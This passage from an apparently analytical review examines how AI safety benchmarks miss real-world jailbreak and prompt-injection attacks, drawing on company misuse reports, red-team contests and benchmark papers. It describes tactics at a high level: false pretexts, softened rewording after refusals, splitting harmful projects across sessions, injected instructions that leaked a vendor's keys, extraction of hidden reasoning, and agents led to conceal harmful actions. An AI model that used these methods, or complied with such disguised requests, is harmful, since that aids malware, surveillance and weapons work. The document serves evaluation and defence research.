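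OpenAI did respond, and about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time against the version of ChatGPT that it released in November 2023. Shen and colleagues then changed some of the words in the most effective prompts. The attack success rate rose from 47.7% with the original wording to 77.8% when they changed 5% of the words and 85.7% when they changed 10%. A benchmark that contained only the original prompts would therefore have made ChatGPT look much safer than it was, even against people who used the same tactics and only edited the text.

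### What chat logs add

Chat logs include failed attempts and idle experiments as well as the kind of jailbreaks that people think worth posting. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) combined ordinary chats, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with conversations from two DEF CON hacker conferences and from ShareGPT, a former site where users posted their wildest chats. Jailbreak attempts largely overlapped with normal conversation on several measures of complexity.

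This fits the view that most attackers don't write anything elaborate, but the method could have missed the cleverest attacks. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a program rated both the user's messages and the model's answers as toxic. This would exclude a polite, well-disguised request and could include an insult that drew an insulting reply. Complexity also doesn't measure originality, since a short, simple prompt can use a new tactic.

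Even in the logs from the conferences and ShareGPT, most of the conversations the researchers read were not jailbreak attempts. People asked general-knowledge questions or tested what the system could do, and the researchers thought this was probably preparation for a later attempt. Benchmarks that start with a finished attack leave out this preparation.

People often jailbreak chatbots out of curiosity. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed chatbot users, and 228 of them, roughly a quarter, said they had tried it. They wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, to entertain themselves, or to get information it had refused to give. Of the 168 men in this group, 85 wanted the information, and slightly more gave each of the other two reasons. Public collections of jailbreaks therefore probably contain many attacks by hobbyists,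 who may enjoy an elaborate trick for its own sake. Someone who wants working malware has no reason to use an elaborate trick if a plain request works.

### How companies collect misuse cases

AI companies can use automated detection, their own investigations and tips from outsiders to find attacks that nobody posts online. Anthropic used automated safeguards and investigations to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024.

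The most detailed recent source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The users include suspected state hackers, criminals, propagandists and weapons developers. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical.

The companies describe the attackers' goals in much more detail than the wording of their requests, and a single operation can involve several kinds of request. The cases can therefore illustrate how people attack, but they can't show what percentage of attacks take each form.

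### Open requests

Some attackers asked directly for what they wanted. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic told Claude, Anthropic's model, to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into radio news stories. A Russian procurement manager had Claude write briefings that openly described plans to evade European trade controls.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware used by APT28, a Russian government hacking group, that sent prompts to an open coding model while running on a victim's computer. The prompts were plain requests for commands to list information about the computer and copy its documents. They contained no jailbreak, and an IT department might want the same commands.

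Anthropic describes nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion, and mentions Claude refusing a request in only two. Anthropic may have left out some refusals, but rewriting a news article is also an ordinary request for a chatbot. The harm came from publishing the rewritten article under a false name on a fake news site.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of the threat activity the company sees in a gray zone, where requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. HarmBench's developers tried to screen out such requests. This avoids penalising a model for helping honest users, but it also excludes much of what these attackers asked for.

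Other open requests were as blunt as anything in a benchmark. An Iranian malware developer sent Claude direct, plainly malicious requests. OpenAI's models refused "clearly malicious" requests from accounts with links to Russian-speaking criminals, according to IT Brew (2025). Some attackers do use such open language, at least on the first try, which counts against Golchin and Wetter's assumption that even barely skilled attackers seldom do.

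### Excuses and softer wording

After a refusal, attackers often gave a false reason for the request. In one of Google's cases, a hacker with links to China asked the Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which security researchers attack practice systems, and Gemini helped. The hacker began many later prompts with similar claims and, according to Google, did so for several weeks. An Iranian state group claimed to be a student working on a final project, or to be writing a paper.

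These pretexts are not creative attacks by the standard used here, because claiming a false profession and giving a harmless-sounding purpose are among the best-known jailbreak tactics. Contestants also relied on harmless-seeming contexts in the challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, where this was the technique they most often used on its own.

Some attackers only had to choose milder words. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral labels and kept the scoring. The people behind a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia also got further by toning down requests that Claude had refused. After a request for a report on suppressing dissent failed, a user in China tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as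 targets for police control.

This evidence supports the more important part of Golchin and Wetter's argument, that refusals depend too much on wording. It also shows that a benchmark can miss successful attacks if it stops at the first refusal. A model that refuses a blunt request gets full marks on that prompt, even if it accepts a milder version a minute later.

### Harmful projects in harmless-looking parts

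The Iranian malware developer worked through free accounts in 16 single-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. But the developer also split the project into web-development tasks that each looked harmless, and Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the work continued in later, smaller sessions. The finished tools included fake login pages and a program that recorded what people typed.

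In this case, Anthropic could tell little from a 90% refusal rate about whether the developer would end up with working malware, although that rate would look respectable in a benchmark.

An invented example shows how refusals can be common for whole requests and rare for the parts. Suppose a model refuses 90% of open requests for a certain program. The attacker divides the program into ten parts, and the model refuses each part 5% of the time. If the refusals are independent, the chance that the model accepts all ten parts is

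0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The open request would work only 10% of the time. If the attacker can reword each refused part once, and each reworded part also has a 5% chance of refusal, the chance of getting all ten parts rises to (1 − 0.05²)¹⁰, or about 97.5%. Real refusals are unlikely to be independent, and some parts may be impossible to disguise, so the actual numbers could be very different. But a benchmark that measured only the 90% refusal rate for the open request would not detect the problem.

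A team in Yemen used the same approach to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. They hid the software's purpose and spread the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of their requests. The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI (2025) describes Russian-speaking malware developers who worked through multiple accounts.

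Adding longer conversations to a benchmark would only partly solve this. Each attack by Scale AI's testers took place within one conversation, so the model could in principle detect where the conversation was heading. When an attack is split across sessions or accounts, the model never processes the parts together. Only someone who can compare the accounts has a chance of recognising the overall project.

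Some attacks have no part that looks suspicious on its own. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The company's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. Nothing in an individual exchange revealed that the company was charging users who believed they were talking to real people, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled.

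Benchmarks also leave out the account investigations that developers can use to catch attackers. Anthropic caught the rocket team and the malware developer this way, after the model had already answered some of their requests. A company may therefore be better at stopping attackers than a low refusal rate suggests, though a high rate may also overstate its ability.

### Copied attacks and new ones

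None of the cases above depended on a famous jailbreak from a public list, as far as the companies describe them. The attackers were more likely to reuse their own methods. The capture-the-flag player reused an excuse that had worked, and a Russian-speaking criminal reused a prompt injection. The criminal hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and the system revealed its passwords and keys. The criminal then tried the same approach on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with small changes for each.

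Google's analysts found another form of prompt injection in FRUITSHELL, a hacking tool that attackers have used in real operations. Its code contains prompts meant to mislead AI systems that check it for malware.

The most inventive attacks in Anthropic's report came from rival AI companies in China. They wanted Claude's private reasoning, which Anthropic hides because competitors can train their own models on it. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting it. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Another, Moonshot AI, found a way to recover hidden reasoning by carrying coded references to it from one session into another.

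Moonshot's method would probably count as a creative attack when compared with any benchmark made of harmful requests. The reasoning could be about something as harmless as a spreadsheet, so a judge looking for harmful content would not flag it. The 12,000 requests also show that real attackers can automate their search, as benchmark developers do.

The companies' broader statements about novelty are mostly about what attackers did to their victims, such as stealing passwords or tricking people with fake emails. Anthropic writes that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique, and OpenAI writes that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks". These statements are weak evidence of how inventive people are when they attack the model itself, because someone could use a new jailbreak to write an ordinary scam email.

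Google (2026) reported seeing no direct attacks by state-backed hacking groups on frontier models or AI products, although private companies often tried to copy its models. Google evidently doesn't count false pretexts as direct attacks, since it had already described state-backed groups using them.

### Taking the request to another model

An attacker can also switch to a different model when one refuses. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the developers of a platform for life scientists found that Claude was refusing some of their users' requests. They built a system that sent those requests to more permissive models, and tested it to check that the sensitive prompts never reached Claude.

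Another user, a researcher, wanted help with bird flu experiments that could have made the virus more dangerous to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two weaker ones, which Anthropic believes gave only limited help. In this case, resistance to attack reduced the harm even though the researcher never gave up.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. A developer can learn from a model's benchmark score whether that model helped, but not whether the attacker got the help elsewhere, which matters more to a government or a potential victim.

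### What professional testers do differently

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 of the company's AI products when it published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The paper says red teaming is meant to go beyond safety benchmarks for models by imitating real attacks on complete systems. A complete system includes the software around the model, the data it can read and the actions it can take.

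The attacker could steal keys from the AI vendor because the testing system held them and could pass them on. A test of the same model in an ordinary chat window would have missed the most serious consequence of the attack, because the model would have had no keys to reveal.

Microsoft's experience is weaker evidence about real attackers than a record of real attacks, because its testers choose which attacks to imitate. Experts may overlook crude methods or prefer interesting ones. Microsoft acknowledges in its paper that many questions about how to run red teaming remain open, and that some scepticism about its effectiveness is healthy.

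Anthropic's investigators drew a related conclusion from the biology cases, arguing that developers need information about the user and the user's institution as well as the request. The same experiment can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, so a filter that checks only the request often can't distinguish between the two purposes. Standard benchmarks send prompts without any user history or identity.

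### Attacks missing from the records

The evidence from deployed systems may omit the most inventive attacks because nobody detected them. Automated safeguards are better at catching attacks their developers anticipated, so new tactics are more likely to go undetected. Some known attacks also went unnoticed for a while. In one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude complied across many sessions before Anthropic intervened.

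Companies also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic's preference for novel cases should make its attackers look more inventive than average, but the novelty may be in the crime and not in the prompts. A company has good reason to withhold a new jailbreak that still works. Commercial interests may influence the choice too, since Anthropic competes with the AI companies it accuses of copying Claude.

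For these reasons, the records can't show that creative attacks are rare. A Good–Turing estimate of how often new kinds of attack appear would need a random sample of real attacks, which a company would have to provide. The published cases show that attackers can cause serious trouble without a new tactic, so a low score on single prompts is a poor guarantee of safety, even if the critics overestimate how inventive most attackers are.

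Some attackers don't use AI companies' models. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that by 2026 attackers would be running models on their own computers, where the companies couldn't watch them. Anthropic's cases from 2026 show that plenty of attackers still want the companies' models, but some now use both company and local models. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service and designed it to run on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the development work on Claude but not the system itself.

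## What benchmark authors say about their own coverage

Benchmark developers choose their own test items, so they are well placed to tell readers which attacks are missing. Some do this in detail and others hardly at all, as three recent benchmarks show. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that writes new prompts for each round of testing instead of reusing a fixed list. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presents BELLS, a benchmark for filters that screen messages before a model answers them. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) presents the Palit set, 500 prompts for testing the same kind of filter.

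The table compares these with three older benchmarks. All six put the whole attack in one message, so they can't include the gradual, multi-message attacks that worked so well for Scale AI's testers.

| Benchmark | Who or what wrote the requests | Source of the tactics | Renewal | What the developers say about missing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Its developers, by hand | 18 attack methods | Fixed requests, replaceable attacks | Rephrasing belongs to the attack method, not the list |
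| *JailbreakBench* | 55% new, the rest from older sets | Attacks that researchers submit | Open to new attacks | Attacks not adapted to a defence show only the minimum risk |
| *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* | 70% new, the rest from earlier work | Social media and earlier papers | Fixed requests | Requests limited to those with easily found answers |
| Palit set (Palit and Woods) | The researchers and three attack tools, plus an existing dataset for comparison | Research papers and the tools' own attacks | Repeat the same test over time | Attacks that need heavy computing left out; the rest may not resemble real ones |
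| BELLS (Mariaccia and colleagues) | Mostly older datasets | Online templates, simple encodings and PAIR | Calls for continued testing | Single text messages only, so complex misuse may be missed |
| SSP-Bench (Deniz and colleagues) | A language model, using incident reports and older attack collections | Eight ways of altering a prompt | New prompts in each run | Not discussed among the limitations |

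### Silence, caution, exclusion and measurement

Benchmark developers respond in four ways to the gap between their tests and the creative attacks people make. They leave it out of their papers, warn about it without testing it, exclude certain attacks and explain why, or try to measure it. Many papers do more than one of these.

Deniz and colleagues list limitations concerning the judges, the models that guide the generator, the leaderboards they compared and the number of subjects covered, but they don't mention missed attacks. They warn in their introduction that a model with a good benchmark score may fail against new attacks, but they present this as a problem with fixed benchmarks.

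A general warning is more common. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tests the AI agent OpenClaw in 47 scenarios and cautions that they "cannot capture all possible attack techniques". This is true of any benchmark, so a reader learns little about this one. Mariaccia and colleagues are more helpful because they name what they left out, including multi-message conversations and attacks using images, so a developer knows what else to test.

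Palit and Woods excluded attacks that search for strings of characters because they lacked the computing power for the searches, and because earlier research had found that most attacks on machine-learning systems use simple methods. The records of misuse by state hackers and criminals support the second reason. But attackers don't need to run the searches themselves. The researchers who introduced AdvBench found their strings using open models, and the strings still worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Palit and Woods also admit that their remaining attacks may not represent real ones, because they drew on researchers' attacks instead of intelligence about actual attackers.

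None of the six benchmarks compares its attacks with a sample of attacks from real users. Palit and Woods came closest to measuring part of the gap between the two by reporting how often filters missed handwritten attacks and attacks from three tools, HouYi, Garak and PromptMap. In their most striking result, GPT-3.5 acted as a filter and was given a description of the application it was protecting. It missed every handwritten attack but none of the attacks from Garak or PromptMap.

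That would strongly support the critics of automated attacks, but it conflicts with another figure in the paper. The published percentages imply that 81 of the 379 malicious prompts were handwritten. In the same test, GPT-3.5 supposedly caught 98.9% of all malicious prompts. That means it missed about four, so it can't also have missed all 81 handwritten ones.

The figures for Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, are more consistent with each other. Without the description of the application, it missed 67% of the handwritten attacks, 22% of HouYi's, 42% of Garak's and 86% of PromptMap's. LLM Guard, an open-source filter, missed 31% of the handwritten attacks and 88% of PromptMap's. So the handwritten attacks were not consistently the hardest to catch. Palit and Woods warn that the groups are small. With 81 prompts, a rate near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The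 handwritten prompts also used documented techniques such as role-play and encoding, so the comparison can't show how the filters would handle creative attacks.

A benchmark can also include several versions of each request to measure the effect of rewording. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 450 unsafe instructions and 20 linguistic mutations, according to Mariaccia and colleagues. A test like this can measure a model's sensitivity only to the mutations it includes.

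*AutoPI* argues for reporting coverage alongside the attack success rate, and sorts prompt injections into categories so that researchers can compare what different attackers cover. In an experiment it cites, researchers added attacks that clustered on two templates to a model's safety training, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The added examples did not help against the unseen attacks and may have made the model slightly worse at resisting them. Reporting coverage at least lets readers see which attacks a low success rate is based on.

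### Short requests in SSP-Bench

A language model writes SSP-Bench's safety prompts using a category of harm, examples from older attack collections and summaries of real incidents involving AI. Three small open models answer the prompts, and their results guide the next round of writing. After eight rounds, the program had 4,656 candidates and selected 1,768 of them for the benchmark.

The instructions for the language model, included in an appendix, specify direct requests of one to three sentences and under 500 characters, without role-play, hypothetical situations or social engineering. The stated reason is that "Real users type concise requests, not essays."

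This describes many users reasonably well, including some malicious ones, such as the Iranian malware developer who made blunt requests to Claude, but it doesn't fit people who write jailbreaks well. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected online averaged 555 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters. Even attackers who start with a short request may change tactics after a refusal.

The finished prompts in SSP-Bench are less plain than the instructions suggest. The program altered 938 of the 1,768 prompts (53%), using eight kinds of mutation. Deniz and colleagues print three randomly drawn prompts, two of which present the request as fiction. But the mutations come from a fixed set, and every prompt is a single message written without knowing how the target model will respond.

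The safety score therefore measures how often a model gives a safe answer to new, short, harmful requests, some of them lightly disguised. Using new prompts is useful because a model can't have memorised them during training. Two people also labelled 200 of the prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline, based on whether a model ought to refuse them, and agreed on 93.5%. They did not judge whether an attacker would write these prompts.

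The way the program chooses prompts makes the score better suited to ranking models than to estimating how vulnerable they are. One of its criteria, called separability, is

*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of models that respond safely. If half of the models do, the value is 0.25, the highest possible. If an attack works on every model, *p* is 0 and so is the separability. The attack gets full marks for difficulty, but that carries less weight. In an earlier step, the program discards prompts on which the three small models all succeed or all fail.

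This procedure tends to discard new tactics that work on every model, which a safety team would want to know about. Deniz and colleagues have a sensible reason for this choice, because a prompt that every model fails doesn't help rank them. The score is meant for ranking models rather than for estimating how often attacks succeed.

The percentage also depends heavily on the judge. Across 20 models, the main judge rated an average of 75% of answers safe, while a second judge rated 96% safe. The models ranked similarly under both, and Deniz and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores depend on the judge. They don't explain why Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, scores 85.5% in the main results but 13.5% in the comparison of judges, although the main judge apparently produced both scores.

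A high score can't show that a model would resist someone who rewords a refused request, builds up to it over several messages, or hides instructions in a web page. The privacy part of SSP-Bench suggests how much framing can matter. Researchers inserted invented personal details into medical and legal documents and tried to extract them through six kinds of task. GPT-5 mini revealed details in none of the tests where it acted as a database agent, but in 93.4% of those that asked it to paraphrase a document. The database agent had explicit privacy rules to follow, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Still, an average over the six tasks would hide that the model almost always failed the paraphrasing task.

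### How BELLS weighs its attacks

Mariaccia and colleagues converted 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, into attack prompts. They made 3,557 prompts with narrative templates, such as role-play, and 548 with simple changes to the text, such as encoding or reversing it. PAIR, which revises its prompts after a failure, produced only 60.

The BELLS paper calls its dataset "exhaustive" and says it covers the major categories of harm and the attack techniques in the literature. This claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's limitations section. BELLS contains no multi-message attacks, although researchers had already described some, such as Crescendo. The 60 PAIR prompts are the only ones that an attacker revised in response to a target, and they have little influence on the score.

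To stop the templates from dominating, Mariaccia and colleagues base 70% of each attack type's weight on its share of the prompts and divide the other 30% equally among the three types. The weight for PAIR is

0.7 × 60/4,165 + 0.3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.11

Detecting disguised attacks counts for a quarter of the overall BELLS score, which runs from 0 to 1. A filter that missed every PAIR prompt would lose at most 0.25 × 0.11, or about 0.028 points, compared with one that caught them all. That is slightly less than the difference between the two best systems in the study, GPT-4 at 0.926 and Grok 2 at 0.896. A buyer looking only at the overall score could easily overlook a complete failure against the most adaptive attacks in the test.

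In the separate results, LLM Guard detected some elaborate jailbreaks but none of the plain harmful requests in nine of the 11 categories, and did badly on encoded text. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that filters like this recognise the form of known jailbreaks, not the meaning of the request. They concede that its developers designed LLM Guard to catch jailbreaks, not harmful content in general. But its poor performance on encoded text supports the worry that a test made of familiar templates can make a filter look much better than it is.

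### Why developers leave the gap

Cost is the easiest reason to defend for leaving attacks out. The StrongREJECT team could run and score about a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in 15 minutes for less than a dollar, while Scale AI's professionals could need 120 hours to test one defence. Human grading is expensive too, and the StrongREJECT team spent its entire $2,500 budget on having people judge 1,361 answers. Few academic groups could hire skilled attackers every time a company releases a model. But cost doesn't justify leaving out tactics that are cheap to test, and telling readers which tactics are missing costs nothing.

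Comparability is a more complicated reason. If people attack one model harder than another, or happen to perform better on the day they test it, the results don't compare the two fairly. Deniz and colleagues raise the same objection to automated red teaming of a single model, which produces tests tuned to that model. Giving every model the same prompts avoids this problem but creates another, because a developer may have trained only one of the models on similar prompts.

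JailbreakBench standardises the behaviours, the scoring and the way defences run, but lets the attacks differ, on the expectation that a good attack on one defence will differ from a good attack on another. Researchers can then compare models by giving attackers the same rules and budget. The attacker's skill still affects the result, so a low attack success rate may only mean that no skilled attacker has tried.

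Benchmarks also seem to favour fixed prompts because they are easier to reproduce. JailbreakBench's developers complained that many jailbreak studies withheld their prompts or used closed software, so others couldn't repeat them. They therefore published an archive of prompts and model answers, with details such as how many queries each attack took. Tests with human attackers are harder to repeat because the same person might not have the same idea twice.

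Yet results can be reproducible even when the prompts change. Deniz and colleagues generated SSP-Bench's safety prompts three times and compared the model rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation on the same scale as Spearman's. They report stability as (1 + τ)/2, and the value of 0.966 corresponds to a τ of about 0.93, so the models ranked in nearly the same order each time. However, the three runs used the same generator and similar instructions, so a tactic missing from one run was probably missing from the others, and stable rankings would not reveal the gap.

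Developers disagree most about the risk of publishing attacks. Mariaccia and colleagues keep most of the BELLS prompts private to prevent misuse and to stop companies from tuning their filters to the test. Palit and Woods suspected such tuning when filters were more accurate on Deepset, a public collection of prompt injections, than on their own new set. The evidence is mixed because Deepset also has a larger share of harmless messages, which can raise a filter's accuracy even if it catches fewer attacks. LLM Guard was more accurate on Deepset than on the new set (76% versus 67%) but caught a smaller share of the attacks (41% versus 60%).

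JailbreakBench's developers, by contrast, published their attacks, partly so that others could train models to resist them. StrongREJECT's developers reduced the risk by choosing only requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This makes answers safe to publish and easy to check, but it excludes the requests for which a malicious user would gain most from an AI model, whereas HarmBench's developers had sought out requests that a search engine couldn't answer.

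The danger of publishing a working attack justifies keeping the prompt private, but not leaving the tactic out of the test or withholding which tactics the test includes. Mariaccia and colleagues show that a developer can publish the types of attack and the number of prompts of each type without releasing the full dataset. But outsiders then can't easily check whether the prompts are as varied or realistic as the developer claims.

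### How scores lose their cautions

Researchers who reuse a benchmark often omit the cautions published with it. JailbreakBench warns that a proper test of a defence needs attacks tailored to that defence. Testing only with attacks that worked on an undefended model can establish a minimum success rate for attackers, but not the worst case.

Mariaccia and colleagues cite JailbreakBench and take some of their requests from it, but they don't repeat this warning. They give every filter the same set of attack prompts, so the attacks can't have been tailored to each one. GPT-4 caught about 87% of the disguised attacks. By JailbreakBench's reasoning, the 13% it missed is a minimum, and an attacker who could experiment on the filter would probably get through more often. A low score on BELLS can still show that a filter is weak, but a high score is much less conclusive evidence that it is strong.

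In a one-sentence summary, Mariaccia and colleagues misdescribe JailbreakBench too, saying it has 200 behaviours for testing resistance to jailbreaks. Only 100 of these are harmful, and the other 100 are harmless counterparts for checking whether a model refuses too much. The slip is small, but a reader who relied on it would think the jailbreak test was twice as large as it is.

Leaderboards can lose even more information by averaging scores. Deniz and colleagues examined aiXamine, a leaderboard they helped create, which combined nine tests into one safety score. Seven measured whether models refused harmful requests, and two measured whether their output contained offensive language. The combined score was almost uncorrelated with the models' ranking on SSP-Bench (τ = −0.02). When the score included only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.67.

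Llama 3.3 70B had a safety score of 93.8% on aiXamine but gave safe answers to only 51.7% of the SSP-Bench prompts. Qwen3.5-27B came last of 14 selected models on aiXamine but third on SSP-Bench. Someone choosing a model by its overall aiXamine score could have rejected one of the models that refused most reliably.

HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, averages HarmBench with other tests, including XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests. On the ten models that Deniz and colleagues could compare, XSTest ranked models in roughly the opposite order to SSP-Bench (τ = −0.51), though HELM Safety's overall score still agreed fairly well with SSP-Bench (τ = 0.60). But a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether a model did well because it resisted attacks or because it helped with harmless requests.

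*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) criticises using an automated attacker's success on a benchmark as evidence that automation is replacing human red teaming. Every benchmark covers a particular set of harms, attacks and settings, and the standard ones are in English and come from teams in a few countries. An automated attacker that beats people on such a test may be no use for finding failures in other languages or places. A company that replaced its human testers because of that result could lose the people most likely to notice those failures.

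## Benchmarks that add human-written or changing attacks

Benchmark developers can cover more of the attacks people make by hiring people to write attacks or collecting them from contests. They can also have a program write new attacks for each edition. All three methods can add attacks that a fixed list would miss, but developers can still remove the unusual ones when they select attacks, or hide their effect when they average the results.

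### Prompts from hired red teamers

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, ranked models by how many of 1,000 human-written prompts drew a seriously harmful answer. Ten full-time red teamers, with backgrounds ranging from chemistry to advertising and music education, wrote the prompts. Scale AI chose them for their creativity and different approaches after three rounds of interviews, which included quizzes and live attempts to get harmful answers from open models.

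The writers wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch, without targeting a particular model. They had practiced on three commercial models that weren't on the leaderboard, and Scale AI left those 212 practice prompts out of the test. A safety team member who hadn't written any of the prompts or seen any of the models' answers made the final selection.

These precautions stop the prompts from favouring one model, but also remove much of what made people effective in the 2024 trial by Li and colleagues, where testers could adapt to the target over several messages. The leaderboard's prompts are all single messages, and their writers usually had no target model to try them on.

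The set probably contained tactics that public benchmarks lacked. The red teamers had developed their own jailbreaks, most of which were unavailable elsewhere, according to Scale AI. Even their direct requests often used slang, memes or indirect references. But the prompts averaged only 290 characters, and those of 1,000 to 1,999 characters worked best, so an average over the whole set gives the most effective prompts little weight.

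### Scoring the request and the answer separately

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a newer Scale AI test with 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts cover eight kinds of help an attacker might want, such as breaking into a system or stealing data, and use 20 tactics. Scale AI ran them on six models in September 2026. An open model did worst, giving harmful and usable answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%.

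Under Scale AI's scoring rules, graders first rate the request without looking at the answer, because how harmful the answer is can affect how malicious the request looks. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working code, for example, brings the user closer than an explanation of an attack does, because the user no longer has to write the code and may need only a target.

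The two ratings together determine how serious a failure is. For example, writing a working scanner for software weaknesses is a medium-severity failure if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. The testers also write four versions of the same topic to check that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

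A benchmark that rates the request separately from the answer can include gray-zone requests without treating every helpful answer as a failure. HarmBench's developers tried to screen out these requests, even though real attackers often make them.

The rules also cover two common attacker tactics, inventing a cover story and splitting a request into parts. Graders ignore cover stories and rate the underlying request. They score a conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as handing over the tool. But the published percentages come from single messages, so they don't measure how well the six models resist an attacker who splits a project across several messages. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, then having experts examine what the models build.

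### From contest entries to a benchmark

Contests bring in many more people than a company could hire. Players in two early contests, HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust, solved puzzles, but later contests have used scenarios closer to real work. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, has run several of them.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Participants attacked AI agents in 44 scenarios, including one with a medical assistant that had access to patients' records. They could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in data it would read. The site hid the models' names. It also gave quick feedback, so participants could revise their attacks. Automated judges made the first decision on each entry, and experts from government AI institutes handled appeals.

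To turn the entries into a benchmark, the researchers had a stricter judge model recheck the successful attacks, then sampled up to five for each pairing of a scenario and a model. This left 4,700 attacks, which they ran on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten. The two models from outside the contest were also vulnerable.

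Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later Gray Swan contest with a harder task. The attacker had to make an agent do something harmful and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a judge model scored the reply. The researchers kept up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of scenario and model.

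| | Contest of spring 2025 | Contest with concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks kept for the benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Prize money per attack kept | About $37 | About $15 |

Besides prize money, a contest requires building the scenarios, running the site and paying for the models' answers, but it is still a cheap way to get many human-written attacks.

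In the concealment contest, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. As in earlier trials, the rate depends on the denominator. Contestants found at least one attack that worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The rules restrict which attacks people can try. In the concealment contest, the organisers set the harmful action in advance, and attackers could fill in only one marked piece of text and could not reply to the agent during the conversation. This ruled out attacks that depend on choosing an unexpected target or building up over several messages. In other ways, contestants had it easier than a real attacker, because they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues also asked companies to switch off the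 separate filters that some put around their models.

### Tactics that contestants found

In the spring 2025 contest, people often used imitation reasoning much like the fake chain of thought that OpenAI described as new when GPT-Red found it. In the concealment contest, this tactic had the highest success rate of the 27 the researchers identified, at 4.3%. If contestants used the tactic first, GPT-Red's discovery is weaker evidence that machines can invent attacks before people do.

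A few contestants had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 came from one contestant and used one template, which presents the conversation as a simulation. Three other templates that worked widely also came from one person each.

Contest prizes can encourage this kind of reuse. The spring 2025 contest paid partly for the total number of successes, which rewards applying one good template everywhere. It also paid for being the first to break a model, which gives people more reason to try something new.

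Contestants in the concealment contest kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate, so they had not run out of attacks that worked. They may not have kept finding new tactics, though, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates, and a template with a few words changed counted as another success. A Good–Turing estimate based on tactics would better indicate how many had not yet been found.

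### What selection removes

Sampling from contest entries tends to remove the rarest attacks. If the 62,000 successes of spring 2025 were spread evenly over 44 scenarios and 22 models, each pairing would have about

62,000 / (44 × 22) ≈ 64

If the researchers picked at random, an attack that only one person thought of and that worked in only one pairing would have a 5 in 64 chance of being selected, or about 8%. A tactic behind half of the successes in that pairing would have about a 97% chance of appearing at least once. Grouping the attacks by tactic before sampling would give unusual ones a better chance. The stricter judge could also remove unusual attacks if it wrongly classified their results as harmless.

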